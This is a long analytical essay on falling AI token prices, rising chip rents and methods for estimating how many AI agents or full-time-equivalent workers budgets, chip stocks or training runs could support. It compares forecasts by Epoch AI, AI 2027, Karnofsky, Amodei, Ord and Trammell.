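Changes in list prices explain little of the fall in OpenRouter's average price. *OpenRouter in November 2026* (overfeed.news, 2026) draws on daily price records for 374 paid models. Of these, 83 per cent kept the same price throughout November, and the others had 129 cuts and 123 rises. This tally gives every model equal weight, so a cut to one very popular model could still have lowered the average. More likely, users moved to cheaper models and more of their tokens came from the cache.

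Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, takes the OpenRouter data as evidence that the Jevons effect is weakening, with an elasticity falling "ever closer to zero". OpenRouter's measure did fall, from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. But spending stays flat when elasticity is one, not zero, and the measure is calculated as if lower prices caused all the growth in use.

The rent for AI chips rose while spending was flat, which suggests that demand for computing had not dried up. In November, the monthly rent of Nvidia's older H100 chip rose 6.7 per cent and that of the newer B200 rose 10.9 per cent, according to EconoTimes. Token prices were falling while an important cost of producing tokens was rising. This reduces sellers' margins unless they serve each token more efficiently or customers choose smaller models.

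### How few firms make up the total

Kharazian estimates that 1 per cent of businesses account for 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. If these largest customers cut their spending by a tenth, that revenue would fall by 8 per cent, and all the other businesses would have to spend 40 per cent more to make up for it. Many of the largest customers are technology, finance or technical-services companies that depend on venture capital, so a shortage of funding could make them all cut back at once.

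The figures per employee show how far apart firms are:

| Median monthly AI spending per employee | July, first estimate | October | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of firms | $7,400 | $10,200 | 38% |
| Top 10% of firms | $650 | $801 | 23% |
| Median firm | $11.95 | $16.32 | 37% |

In October, a top firm spent more than 600 times as much per employee as the median firm. Huang and colleagues, who found a similar gap in June, saw it as room for growth, because most companies have barely started. Kharazian sees it as a warning that heavy use isn't spreading beyond a few industries. The three months of data slightly support Huang and colleagues' view, since the median firm's spending rose by about the same percentage as the top firms'. But the median rise is only $4.37 per employee, and at that level even a doubling would add little to the total.

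The figures in all three rows rose by more than a fifth, which seems inconsistent with flat spending in August and September. Late transactions explain part of the difference, since the revised July figure reduces the rise for the top firms from 38 per cent to 28. The measures also differ in scope, because the flat series in Phillips's article covers tokens, while AI spending per employee can include subscriptions. Ramp's *2026 Summer Business Spending Report* (2026) separates subscriptions, coding agents, and tokens bought through programming interfaces. A company that moves its staff from metered tokens to subscriptions can spend more on AI while its token spending falls.

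### What the AI companies' accounts add

Anthropic's revenue provides an independent check on Ramp's card data, which miss the nearly half of that revenue that comes through direct contracts and cloud marketplaces (Tunguz, 2026, *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*). According to the filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing, revenue grew 13.6-fold in a year, to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. This supports Ramp's picture of the surge, although the periods differ and Anthropic was also winning customers from OpenAI. Net revenue retention was 900 per cent, which means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before and accounted for much more of the growth than new customers did.

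Tunguz, a venture capitalist, cites the filing against the evidence that spending is lagging behind use. Anthropic's quarterly sales growth jumped from 48 to 132 per cent after Claude Opus 4.5 cut the cost per task in November 2025, and he infers that demand is highly elastic. But Opus 4.5 was also a better model, and the jump came as tokenmaxxing was spreading. The revenue figures also stop in June, before the flat months began, so they can't be used to contradict Ramp's account of the autumn.

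The figures in the same article don't agree when multiplied out. Tunguz's chart of Ramp's data from January 2025 to November 2026 has tokens up 84.8-fold, spending up 28.8-fold and the average price at 0.46 times its starting level. But dividing the rise in spending by the rise in tokens gives a price of 0.34 times the starting level. The three series probably cover different purchases, so combining tokens from one with the price from another will give a misleading result. Tunguz's elasticity of 4.3 for Ramp's customers has this problem. It pairs an 11.1-fold rise in tokens with a 43 per cent fall in price, but his spending figure, a 4.7-fold rise, implies a fall of 58 per cent. With the larger fall, the same formula gives 2.8.

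OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave the company's one figure for the summer in September, when she said that enterprise revenue had grown 32 per cent between June and July. Roytburg adds that the growth seems to have come from a larger market share, in which case competitors lost part of that revenue. The figure also ends in July, just before the flat months in Ramp's data. Anthropic's accounts for July to September would be a much better test, because they would include the contracts and marketplace sales missing from Ramp's data. If Anthropic's revenue also stopped growing, the pause went well beyond the companies that pay through Ramp.

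## Converting compute and money into a number of AI workers

A forecaster can use either a budget or a stock of chips to estimate how many AI workers there could be. The budget determines how many workers a buyer can afford at prices that include the seller's margin. The stock of chips determines how many the hardware could run, whether or not anyone pays for them.

### Starting from a budget

workers = yearly budget ÷ (price per token × tokens per worker-hour × hours run per year)

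Suppose tokens cost $1 per million and a worker uses a million tokens an hour, running all 8,760 hours of the year. Each worker then costs $8,760 a year, and $1 billion pays for about 114,000 of them for a year. If each worker needs 15 times as many tokens, the same budget pays for about 7,600. If prices then fall tenfold, it pays for about 76,000, a third fewer than the original 114,000.

The price in this illustration is realistic for agents. The 50-step agent job priced earlier cost $0.90 per million tokens at GPT-6.2 Astra's rates, because nearly all of its tokens came from the cache. In *AgentX*, a benchmark of long programming sessions, more than 95 per cent of the input came from the cache (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026).

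The token rate is much less certain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, puts human thought at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day (30,000 an hour). It also reports that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on METR's software tasks for work that takes a person an hour. The assumed million is therefore at the top of the measured range.

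The price and the token rate have to cover the same kinds of token, so a forecaster who switches to the lower rate can't keep the price of $1 per million tokens. A person's thoughts correspond to output tokens, which cost $40 per million from a leading model. At 30,000 tokens an hour, $1 billion buys 95,000 workers at that price, compared with 3.8 million at $1.

The bill for a finished project avoids this problem because it includes every kind of charge. Carlini's sixteen agents worked on their C compiler for two weeks and cost just under $20,000. If they ran day and night, that is about $3.72 per agent-hour.

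| Basis | Cost per hour | Cost per year | Workers for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed rate | $1.00 | $8,760 | 114,000 |
| 15 times the tokens | $15.00 | $131,400 | 7,600 |
| 15 times the tokens, a tenth of the price | $1.50 | $13,140 | 76,000 |
| Compiler project | $3.72 | $32,600 | 31,000 |

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. If customers had spent all of it on agents at the compiler's rate, it would have paid for about a million agents running around the clock for those six months.

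### Starting from a stock of chips

workers = chips × share of time in use × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per worker

The last two inputs can come from a benchmark called AgentPerf. According to NVIDIA, it replays recorded programming sessions, including tool use, and counts how many agents a system can serve at once while keeping each above a minimum speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives NVIDIA's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open-weight model. One GB300 chip served 57.5 agents, and one older H200 chip served 1.4.

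NVIDIA tested the chips at 20 and at 60 tokens per second per agent. If the figure of 57.5 belongs to the slower speed, a GB300 produces about 1,150 tokens a second. A company with 100,000 of these chips, in use half the time, could then run an average of 2.9 million agents:

100,000 × 0.5 × 1,150 ÷ 20 = 2,875,000

The 41-fold gap between the two chips is far larger than the difference in their arithmetic speed. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) puts the B200, the generation just before the GB300, at only 2.5 times the speed of the H200. But a chip that runs agents also needs memory for the model and for each agent's history, and fast links to other chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore compares chips on memory and communication as well as arithmetic. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that, by this measure, the world's capacity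 to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. Scaling up the earlier capacity by the growth in computing power alone would therefore have predicted little more than half of the actual capacity.

The two methods can give very different costs per agent. Dean puts the cost of owning a B200 at $50,000. If a GB300 costs the same and lasts four years, each of its 57.5 agents costs about $217 a year, compared with $32,600 for an agent on the compiler project. Part of this 150-fold gap is because Carlini used Claude Opus 4.6, a more expensive model than DeepSeek's. The chip calculation also leaves out the seller's margin and assumes that the chip is never idle. A forecast that takes the number of agents from one method and the cost per agent from the other will therefore be badly wrong.

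### What counts as one worker

Forecasters define a worker in different ways. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) describes a digital employee who works eight hours a day, five days a week, and can carry out a rough instruction without further help. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, define an agent as one continuously running session of a model, which works 168 hours a week, the same hours as 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Some counts measure use rather than capacity. TechNode's *China’s active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026) gives 4.95 million agents in use in China in 2026, which may be far fewer than the country's chips could run.

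The count also depends on speed, because an operator can run fewer copies faster. Dean calculates that 1,000 specialised chips that he expected a leading company to have in 2027 could run either 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Each copy in the smaller fleet is 30 times as fast, but the fleet's total output is about one-fifteenth that of the larger one. An operator might still prefer the smaller fleet for work in which each step depends on the last, because such work can't be divided among many slower copies.

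A worker may also consist of several agents. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its Agent-3 model in March 2027. The scenario equates these copies with 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times human speed. But according to a footnote, each programmer requires the equivalent of about eight copies, so 200,000 copies would make only 25,000 programmers.

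One formula can hold these adjustments:

full-time equivalents = agents × (hours run per week ÷ 40) × speed relative to a person × share of work that succeeds ÷ agents per worker

If all the work succeeds, OpenBrain's fleet comes to 200,000 × 4.2 × 30 ÷ 8, or 3.15 million full-time equivalents. The same fleet could therefore be reported as 200,000 copies, 25,000 very fast programmers or 3.15 million ordinary working weeks.

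The formula's weakest input is the quality of the AI workers. *Counting AGIs*, a post on how many human-level AIs could run at once, describes a scenario with 100 million of them, each as productive as a typical American worker, and compares the effect to doubling the US workforce. That comparison requires each AI to be able to do a whole job. Epoch AI's digital workers only have to match people on tasks that models can already do, and Li and Bye compare only working hours.

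A buyer can avoid several of these problems by pricing finished work instead of running time. In the LessWrong analysis of METR's runs, a solved task cost about 3 per cent of what a person would charge, or $3.60 per hour of human work at a wage of $120 an hour. A year of 2,000 hours would cost $7,200, so $1 billion would buy the output of about 139,000 engineers for a year, regardless of how many agents did the work or how fast they ran. This figure covers only tasks that the models solve. Counting failed attempts and the time people spend checking would reduce it.

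### Epoch AI's estimates of 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million digital workers. It started from computing power equivalent to 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. About 44 per cent of that hardware was running models for users, enough for 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP) a day, given that chips run well below their rated speed. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so this hardware could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

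As a check, Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's actual traffic. ChatGPT handled about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus a quarter more for developer traffic, that makes 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion.

| Tokens per worker per day | Basis | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | Human thinking speed | 80 million |
| 800,000 | METR tasks, low end | 24 million |
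| 8 million | METR tasks, high end | 2.4 million |

The published median of 7 million workers comes from a mixture of these results, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Epoch AI also tried an older method, dividing computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, which gave only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI describes that as 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 100,000 is 70 times smaller than 7 million.

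The hardware input is now out of date. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's total at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the electric power the company disclosed. Using this figure and leaving the other inputs unchanged would raise the median to about 11 million.

Li and Bye's estimate, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, covers the whole industry. They expect the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which every advanced AI chip needs, to limit chip production. They used projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027 to calculate how many GB300-equivalent chips manufacturers could make, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. With the most capable models, these chips would supply as many working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, they would run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours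 as 8 billion employees. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls the figure of nearly 2 billion agents the upper bound.

The figure of 1.9 billion agents implies 33 million chips if each chip runs 57.5 DeepSeek agents, as in the AgentPerf test. The 140 to 700 million employees are equivalent to 33 to 167 million agents running nonstop, or one to five per chip. Li and Bye seem to have assumed this range for the top models, since both ends are round numbers.

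The calculation also assumes that every chip runs agents all the time, but companies need many of their chips for training and experiments. If only 44 per cent ran models, the share Epoch AI used for OpenAI, the range would fall to between 62 and 308 million employees. Li and Bye add that slow data centre construction could delay the hardware.

They also estimated that if a fifth of the fleet's computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. That fifth would supply as many working hours as 28 to 140 million employees. If the low revenue estimate goes with the low number of employees, and the high with the high, a full-time equivalent would cost between $38,000 and $93,000 a year, about as much as many human employees. By contrast, Li and Bye project that leading developers' revenue will reach roughly $1 trillion a year by the end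 of 2027 if it keeps growing fivefold annually. At these prices, $1 trillion would pay for only 11 to 26 million full-time equivalents.

Prices probably couldn't stay at that level with so many chips on the market. A fifth of 33 million chips is 6.6 million, so each would bring in $390,000 to $800,000 a year. At Dean's figure for a B200, a chip would earn back its cost in three to seven weeks, giving competitors a strong incentive to charge less. Duane McMullen, a reader who commented on the article, objected similarly, pointing out that prices have been halving every quarter. Lower prices would let the same revenue pay for more workers, though there might not be enough work for them.

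### The copies in *AI 2027*

OpenBrain's fleet is based on a supplement, Dean's *Compute Forecast*. Dean expected the leading company to have 15 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2027 and to use 6 per cent of its share to run AI researchers. The company's largest model would cost as much to run as one with 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. During 2027, better algorithms would let a smaller model do the same work.

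| | First quarter of 2027 | Fourth quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for AI researchers, in H100-equivalents | 400,000 | 1 million |
| Parameters | 10 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Copies | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Tokens per second per copy | 230 | 430 |

The project's figures don't all agree. The scenario has 200,000 copies in March 2027, while the supplement has 300,000 for that quarter. For the end of the year, the supplement's summary gives about a million copies at 500 words a second, which is 2.6 times the total output of the 600,000 copies in the table.

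The hardware forecasts have held up fairly well so far. Dean predicted 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI counted 15 million in data published in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. But Dean's assumed growth rate of 2.25-fold a year now looks too low, because Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that rate continued from 15 million, the world would have about 163 million by the end of 2027, compared with Dean's forecast of 100 million.

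Spending is also close to the forecast. Dean expected the leading company's computing to cost $40 billion in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of that year, a rate of nearly $40 billion a year.

The scenario's dates have changed more than its hardware assumptions. In November 2025 its authors added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a world in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Without that intervention it would have arrived in 2030, three years later than in the first scenario. Its authors present the new scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

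If AI reaches this level of ability later, the fleet would be larger, because chips accumulate in the meantime. Three more years of 3.3-fold annual growth would multiply the world's computing power by 36. If OpenBrain kept the same share and each copy needed the same amount of hardware, its 300,000 copies would become nearly 11 million. Growth that fast may not last until 2030.

### Reusing the computers that trained the model

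Two older forecasts start from the training run. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), the writer and philanthropist Holden Karnofsky argued that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same amount of computing to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The argument rests on the fact that training a large model takes vastly more computing than running one copy:

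copies for a year = training compute ÷ (compute per token × tokens per copy per year)

Dean's forecast for early 2027 gives more recent inputs of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for training and 10 trillion parameters for the model. By Epoch AI's rule of 2 FLOP per parameter, each token takes 2 × 10¹³ FLOP, so the training compute could produce 10¹⁵ tokens. A copy that thinks at human speed without stopping uses about 263 million tokens a year. The training compute could therefore run 3.8 million copies for a year, or about 16 million full-time equivalents.

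Reaching Karnofsky's number takes a much larger training run. For example, the compute used for a 10³⁰ FLOP training run could run 317 million copies for a year if each copy used 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Dean's model needs a similar amount of compute to run, about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at human thinking speed. The main difference is that Dean's training run is 50 times smaller. If models reach human level with less training than people expected in 2022, they will arrive sooner but in fewer copies.

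Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expected that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and called the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Li and Bye begin their article with this phrase.

Whether a training cluster could run millions of copies depends on the size of the model. Dean's training run lasts about a year, so the cluster performs about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. If it ran models as efficiently as it trained them, it could support these fleets:

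| Model | Copies at 10 times human speed | Copies at 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion parameters, as in Dean's forecast | 375,000 | 38,000 |
| 300 billion active parameters, the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-5 | 12.5 million | 1.25 million |

Amodei's "millions" is therefore plausible for a model of GPT-5's size but too high for the giant model in *AI 2027*. Even the second row may be too high, because chips usually do less useful arithmetic per second when running a model than when training one. Epoch AI assumed they reach 5 to 30 per cent of their rated speed when running models, while Dean's training budget is based on 30 per cent. At the bottom of Epoch AI's range, all four figures would be a sixth as large.

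### The inputs that move the answers most

The table below changes one uncertain input to each estimate and holds the others fixed. The figures for *AI 2027* and Amodei assume that about thirty times as many copies of a model can run if it has a thirtieth of the parameters. This is only roughly true, because each copy also needs memory for its history.

| Estimate | Input changed | Result | Factor |
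|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Tokens per worker per day, from 240,000 to 8 million | 80 million to 2.4 million workers | 33 |
| Li and Bye | Agents per chip, from 1 to 57.5 | 140 million to 8 billion full-time equivalents | 57 |
| AI 2027, early 2027 | Parameters, from 10 trillion to 300 billion | 300,000 to 10 million copies | 33 |
| Amodei, at 10 times human speed | Parameters, from 10 trillion to 300 billion | 375,000 to 12.5 million copies | 33 |
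| Karnofsky | Training compute, from 10³⁰ to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 317 million to 6.3 million copies for a year | 50 |

Errors in the number of chips are small by comparison. Dean's forecast for the end of 2025 was only 20 per cent above Epoch AI's count. The choice of model matters far more, but more copies of a cheaper model may not be able to do the same work. Li and Bye's figure of 8 billion full-time equivalents is based on DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it applies only to jobs that model can do.

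## Testing a forecast of a large fleet

Forecasters who calculate the size of a fleet usually assume that manufacturers can supply the chips without a steep rise in price, that the first capable models will be cheap enough to run in large numbers, and that there will be useful work for every extra copy. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the fleet may never exist or may not matter, even if the arithmetic is correct.

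### Dearer chips and cheaper tokens

In late 2026 the cost of renting AI chips rose while token prices fell. The spot rent for Nvidia's B200 chip, the price for immediate use, was 28 per cent higher in November than in May, according to Silicon Data figures in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said token costs had fallen by nearly 60 per cent over roughly the same period, according to DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), an automatically generated news brief. Silicon Data's index of token prices fell by a similar amount.

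A simple equation shows how both can happen:

chip cost per token = rent per chip-hour ÷ tokens produced per chip-hour

If chip rent rises by 28 per cent and the token price falls by 60 per cent, a seller has to get 3.2 times as many tokens from each chip-hour to keep its margin (1.28 ÷ 0.4). Better software, smaller models and easier requests can each account for part of that increase.

The kind of request matters a great deal. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if they had all run Kimi K2.6, a large open model. The last column below adds the rent per million output tokens, using the B200's rent of $9.52 an hour in late November from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026):

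| Input and output tokens per request | Output tokens per second, all chips | Rent per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | $0.45 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | $1.50 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | $18 |

These costs assume that every chip is always busy, so real costs are higher. They also leave out the savings from cached input. But the 40-fold gap between short and long requests is far larger than a 28 per cent rise in rent. A shift towards smaller models and cached tokens can easily lower the average token price while chips get more expensive. Cheaper tokens also encourage more use, which increases demand for chips. A forecaster therefore can't treat falling token prices as evidence that hardware is plentiful.

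In May, Epoch AI predicted that scarce hardware would raise the price of tokens from large models and that everyday users would move to small ones. Hardware rents have risen, as that argument implies, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since cut the list prices of their flagship models by a fifth. Scarcity may have kept those cuts small.

Renters seem to expect rents to ease. Between May and November, rents rose 22 per cent on 12-month contracts but only 14 per cent on 24-month contracts. If both had cost the same per hour in May, an average rise of 14 per cent over two years, with 22 per cent in the first, would imply a second year only 6 per cent above the May price. Rents for different chips can also move in opposite directions. In the last full week of November, the rent of the newer B300 fell 5.7 per cent while the B200's rose 4.7 per cent.

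Memory prices were also mixed. According to EconoTimes, the spot price of DDR5, the working memory in ordinary computers, rose 1.7 per cent in November, its second monthly rise in a row. NAND, which stores data permanently, fell 15 per cent. AI chips need a third kind, high-bandwidth memory. Howell's *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (2026) links demand for it to shortages across several industries, but also warns of later overcapacity. *The AI Shortage That Could Become a Glut*, an AI-assisted article from The Culled Criterion, reports that for 2027 and 2028 the chief executive of the memory maker Micron expects shortages to get worse, while the research firm TrendForce expects prices to start falling.

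A very large fleet would add to these pressures. Li and Bye's estimate of 1.9 billion agents implies about 33 million GB300-equivalent chips, roughly ten times the number of GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025. If each needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the fleet would draw 66 gigawatts, about a seventh of average electricity use in the United States. Anyone who forecasts a fleet this large at today's rents has to explain where the chips and power will come from. Tunguz reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in the summer that he expected the company to be short of capacity in 2026 and 2027. Jassy benefits from an impression of strong demand because Amazon sells computing, but the rise in rents supports his claim.

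### Copies inside a laboratory and copies for hire

A customer can run as many agents as its budget covers at the market price. A laboratory that runs its own model pays no seller's margin, but it has a limited number of chips and also needs them for training, experiments and paying customers. If the laboratory cuts its prices by accepting a lower margin, its customers can afford more agents, but its own chips can't run any more than before. Better serving software allows both the laboratory and its customers to run more agents.

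For a laboratory:

internal fleet = world's AI computing × laboratory's share × part used for its own agents ÷ computing per agent

The laboratory's share can rise quickly for a while. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing in 2025. If the three companies took all of it, their combined computing would grow 3.3-fold to 5-fold. After that, it could grow no faster than world capacity. Epoch AI makes the same point about the top laboratories, and adds that speeding up the whole buildout would be hard because AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

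Anthropic's computing bill is nearly $40 billion a year. If the company used 6 per cent of it for its own agents, the proportion Dean assumed for *AI 2027*, it would spend about $2.4 billion a year on them. At the November spot rent, that would pay for around 29,000 B200 chips. With one to five agents per chip, the range Li and Bye's figures imply for top models, Anthropic could run between 29,000 and 144,000 agents. It probably pays well below the spot price, so the number could be a few times higher.

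The share of chips used for internal agents is the hardest input for an outsider to check, and a laboratory can change it quickly. If it rose from 6 to 48 per cent, the internal fleet would grow eightfold without any new chips. Customers would notice slower service or tighter limits, but the agents would not appear in any price index. The company would also give up the revenue those chips could have earned. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that profits from serving customers have to pay for research computing, and doubts the common assumption that a laboratory would fill its training cluster with millions of copies. The doubt is reasonable, since AI researchers also need chips for experiments.

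### How long the first copies stay few

Karnofsky and Amodei both expected whoever trains a powerful model to be able to run a vast number of copies at once. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) gives a reason to expect far fewer. Karnofsky and Amodei's argument works best if developers improve models through pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, because the developer pays for it once. If a new ability instead depends on each copy doing much more computing while it works, each copy uses more chips. If each task takes 100 times as much computing, the same hardware can handle only 1 per cent as many tasks.

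Ord also offers a rough rule for comparing the two routes, measured in factors of ten:

effective gain = gain in pre-training + 0.7 × gain in inference

To match a tenfold increase in pre-training, a developer would need about 27 times as much inference (10 to the power of 1 ÷ 0.7), so the same chips would run about 1/27 as many copies. This comparison makes inference look slightly worse than it is, because developers usually spend part of a larger training budget on a bigger model, which also costs more to run.

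The first copies would also be expensive. Each further tenfold increase in inference can make a system up to ten times as expensive to use, and Ord thinks the first AI systems to match people could cost more than human labour. In that case, researchers could study them, and governments could see them demonstrated, before they had large effects on the economy. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* applies this reasoning to Karnofsky's scenario. If the first human-level model needed 100 times the computing he assumed, there would be 3 million copies instead of 300 million.

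Ord's argument depends on when developers use the extra inference. In the same article, he describes how they could use it during training, as DeepMind did with its Go program AlphaGo Zero. At each stage, the model played 25,000 games against itself, searching through thousands of possible moves to improve its play. The developers then trained the model to predict the results of the search, so that the next version played better even before searching. If developers can transfer an ability into a model in this way, the copies need not be expensive to run.

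Even if the first copies are few, the cost of running them falls. Epoch AI puts the fall at 5-fold to 10-fold a year for a given ability. Let c be that yearly factor. Part of the fall comes from cheaper chips, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 1.4-fold a year, and a cheaper chip doesn't run more copies. The rest, c ÷ 1.4, approximates the fall in computing per task, provided that sellers' margins stay the same. If the hardware also grows 3.3-fold a year, as Emberson found for the world as a whole, a fleet that starts m times too small reaches the expected size after:

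t = ln(m) ÷ ln(3.3 × c ÷ 1.4)

| Yearly fall in cost | Fleet 10 times too small | 100 times too small | 100 times too small, no new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 9 months | 17 months | 2.3 years |
| 5-fold | 11 months | 22 months | 3.6 years |
| 1.7-fold | 20 months | 3.3 years | 24 years |

At Epoch AI's rates, a fleet that starts at 1 per cent of the expected size reaches the full size in about a year and a half to two years. That delay matters to a government preparing for the change, but it is too short to justify dismissing the forecast. At the slowest rate, Zhu's estimate for average list prices, catching up takes more than three years. Without new chips the delay is much longer, so hardware scarcity and expensive first copies reinforce each other.

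These times apply to copies with a fixed ability. By the time the old model is cheap, developers may have a better one that again needs a lot of inference. A forecast of 10 million copies of the best model could therefore remain wrong for years, even while 10 million copies of last year's best model are running. However, in METR's records of individual runs, the cost of solved tasks has not risen relative to human wages.

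Heavy inference also doesn't shrink every part of the fleet equally. Ord expects it to help most with tasks that have checkable answers and with those that take people a long time. A user can give a hard proof 1,000 times the usual computing and still give simple questions the usual amount. A company might therefore have only a few thousand copies of a model working on the hardest research problems while millions more do routine work.

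### What a million copies add

A second copy of a research paper is worth almost nothing if the first is already available. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, starts from this observation in his work on automated research. Two factories can make twice as many goods as one, but two teams of researchers make twice the progress only if they do different useful things. Standard models of growth allow for some duplication by letting each doubling of the workforce raise progress by the same proportion. In a simple version:

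effective workers = N^λ

N is the number of copies, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the work divides. If λ is 1, a thousand copies do a thousand times as much work as one copy. If λ is 0.5, they do about 32 times as much.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that even this formula is too generous for very large fleets, because it has no upper limit. However many of today's engineers joined a robot factory, they couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes, since they would have to find, build and test each improvement in turn. He proposes that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" that lets them divide, coordinate and combine their work. If P is the largest number of copies that today's technology can use productively,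 the formula becomes:

effective workers = min(N, P)^λ

| Copies | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, P = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1,585 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 63,096 | 1,000 | 100 |

If tokens become ten times cheaper and a firm uses the whole saving to run ten times as many copies, the same formula gives only a 3.2-fold rise in output when λ is 0.5. Output doesn't rise at all if the firm had already reached the limit.

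Nobody has measured λ well for large fleets. Cursor's early design, in which twenty agents did the work of two or three, implies a value between about 0.23 and 0.37. But Cursor then solved most of the problem by reorganising the agents, so λ depends on the team's design as well as on the task. Separate customer-service requests should have a λ close to 1, because one agent's answer rarely depends on another's. This holds only until there are more agents than requests.

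Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he also sees advantages over human teams, because new copies can start work with everything the others know, without years of education, and can share code and experiment records. That could bring a large one-off jump in the number of researchers who can work together. Developers could later train copies to think more differently from one another, and coordination tools such as Anthropic's agent teams may also keep raising P.

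Trammell doesn't conclude that these limits will stop rapid progress. If parallelization technology improves as quickly as the fleet grows, the standard models still hold. If it improves more slowly, progress may accelerate later or settle at a faster steady rate. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed time. Until someone runs that experiment, counting a million AI researchers as a million human ones is a guess about the most important number in the forecast.

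### Whether there is enough work

Li and Bye ask in the title of their October 2026 article whether there is work for hundreds of millions of agents, and leave the answer open. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers, each of whom would have to find work for 1.4 to 7 full-time equivalents from Li and Bye's fleet of top models. Li and Bye expect a glut of agents if demand grows too slowly.

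Their revenue figures give one way to estimate how long a glut might last. If the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year from the $1 trillion projected for the end of 2027, it would take 7 to 12 months to reach the $2.6 to $5.3 trillion that the fleet would bring in at current prices. If it only doubled each year, it would take 1.4 to 2.4 years. The glut could last longer because companies would be adding chips in the meantime, though lower prices would let customers use more agents for the same money. Token spending among Ramp's customers was flat in the autumn, which makes fivefold growth look less likely to continue than it did in the summer.

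In May, Epoch AI had worried about the opposite problem, that demand would outgrow capacity. It estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about 10-fold. The demand figure came partly from the number of tokens that Google and other providers processed, and much of that growth may come from smaller models and lower prices. Epoch AI acknowledges that the figure therefore doesn't show how demand for a large model grows at a fixed price.

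Epoch AI based a second estimate on heavy users. It took the token use of Meta's employees and a reported allowance of up to $300 a day for some Apple engineers, then applied these rates to all the software engineers in the world who use AI daily. The result was between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. Both ends of this range are doubtful as measures of useful work, because Meta's employees were competing on a leaderboard at the time and many engineers may never use their full allowance.

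### Agents at the weekend

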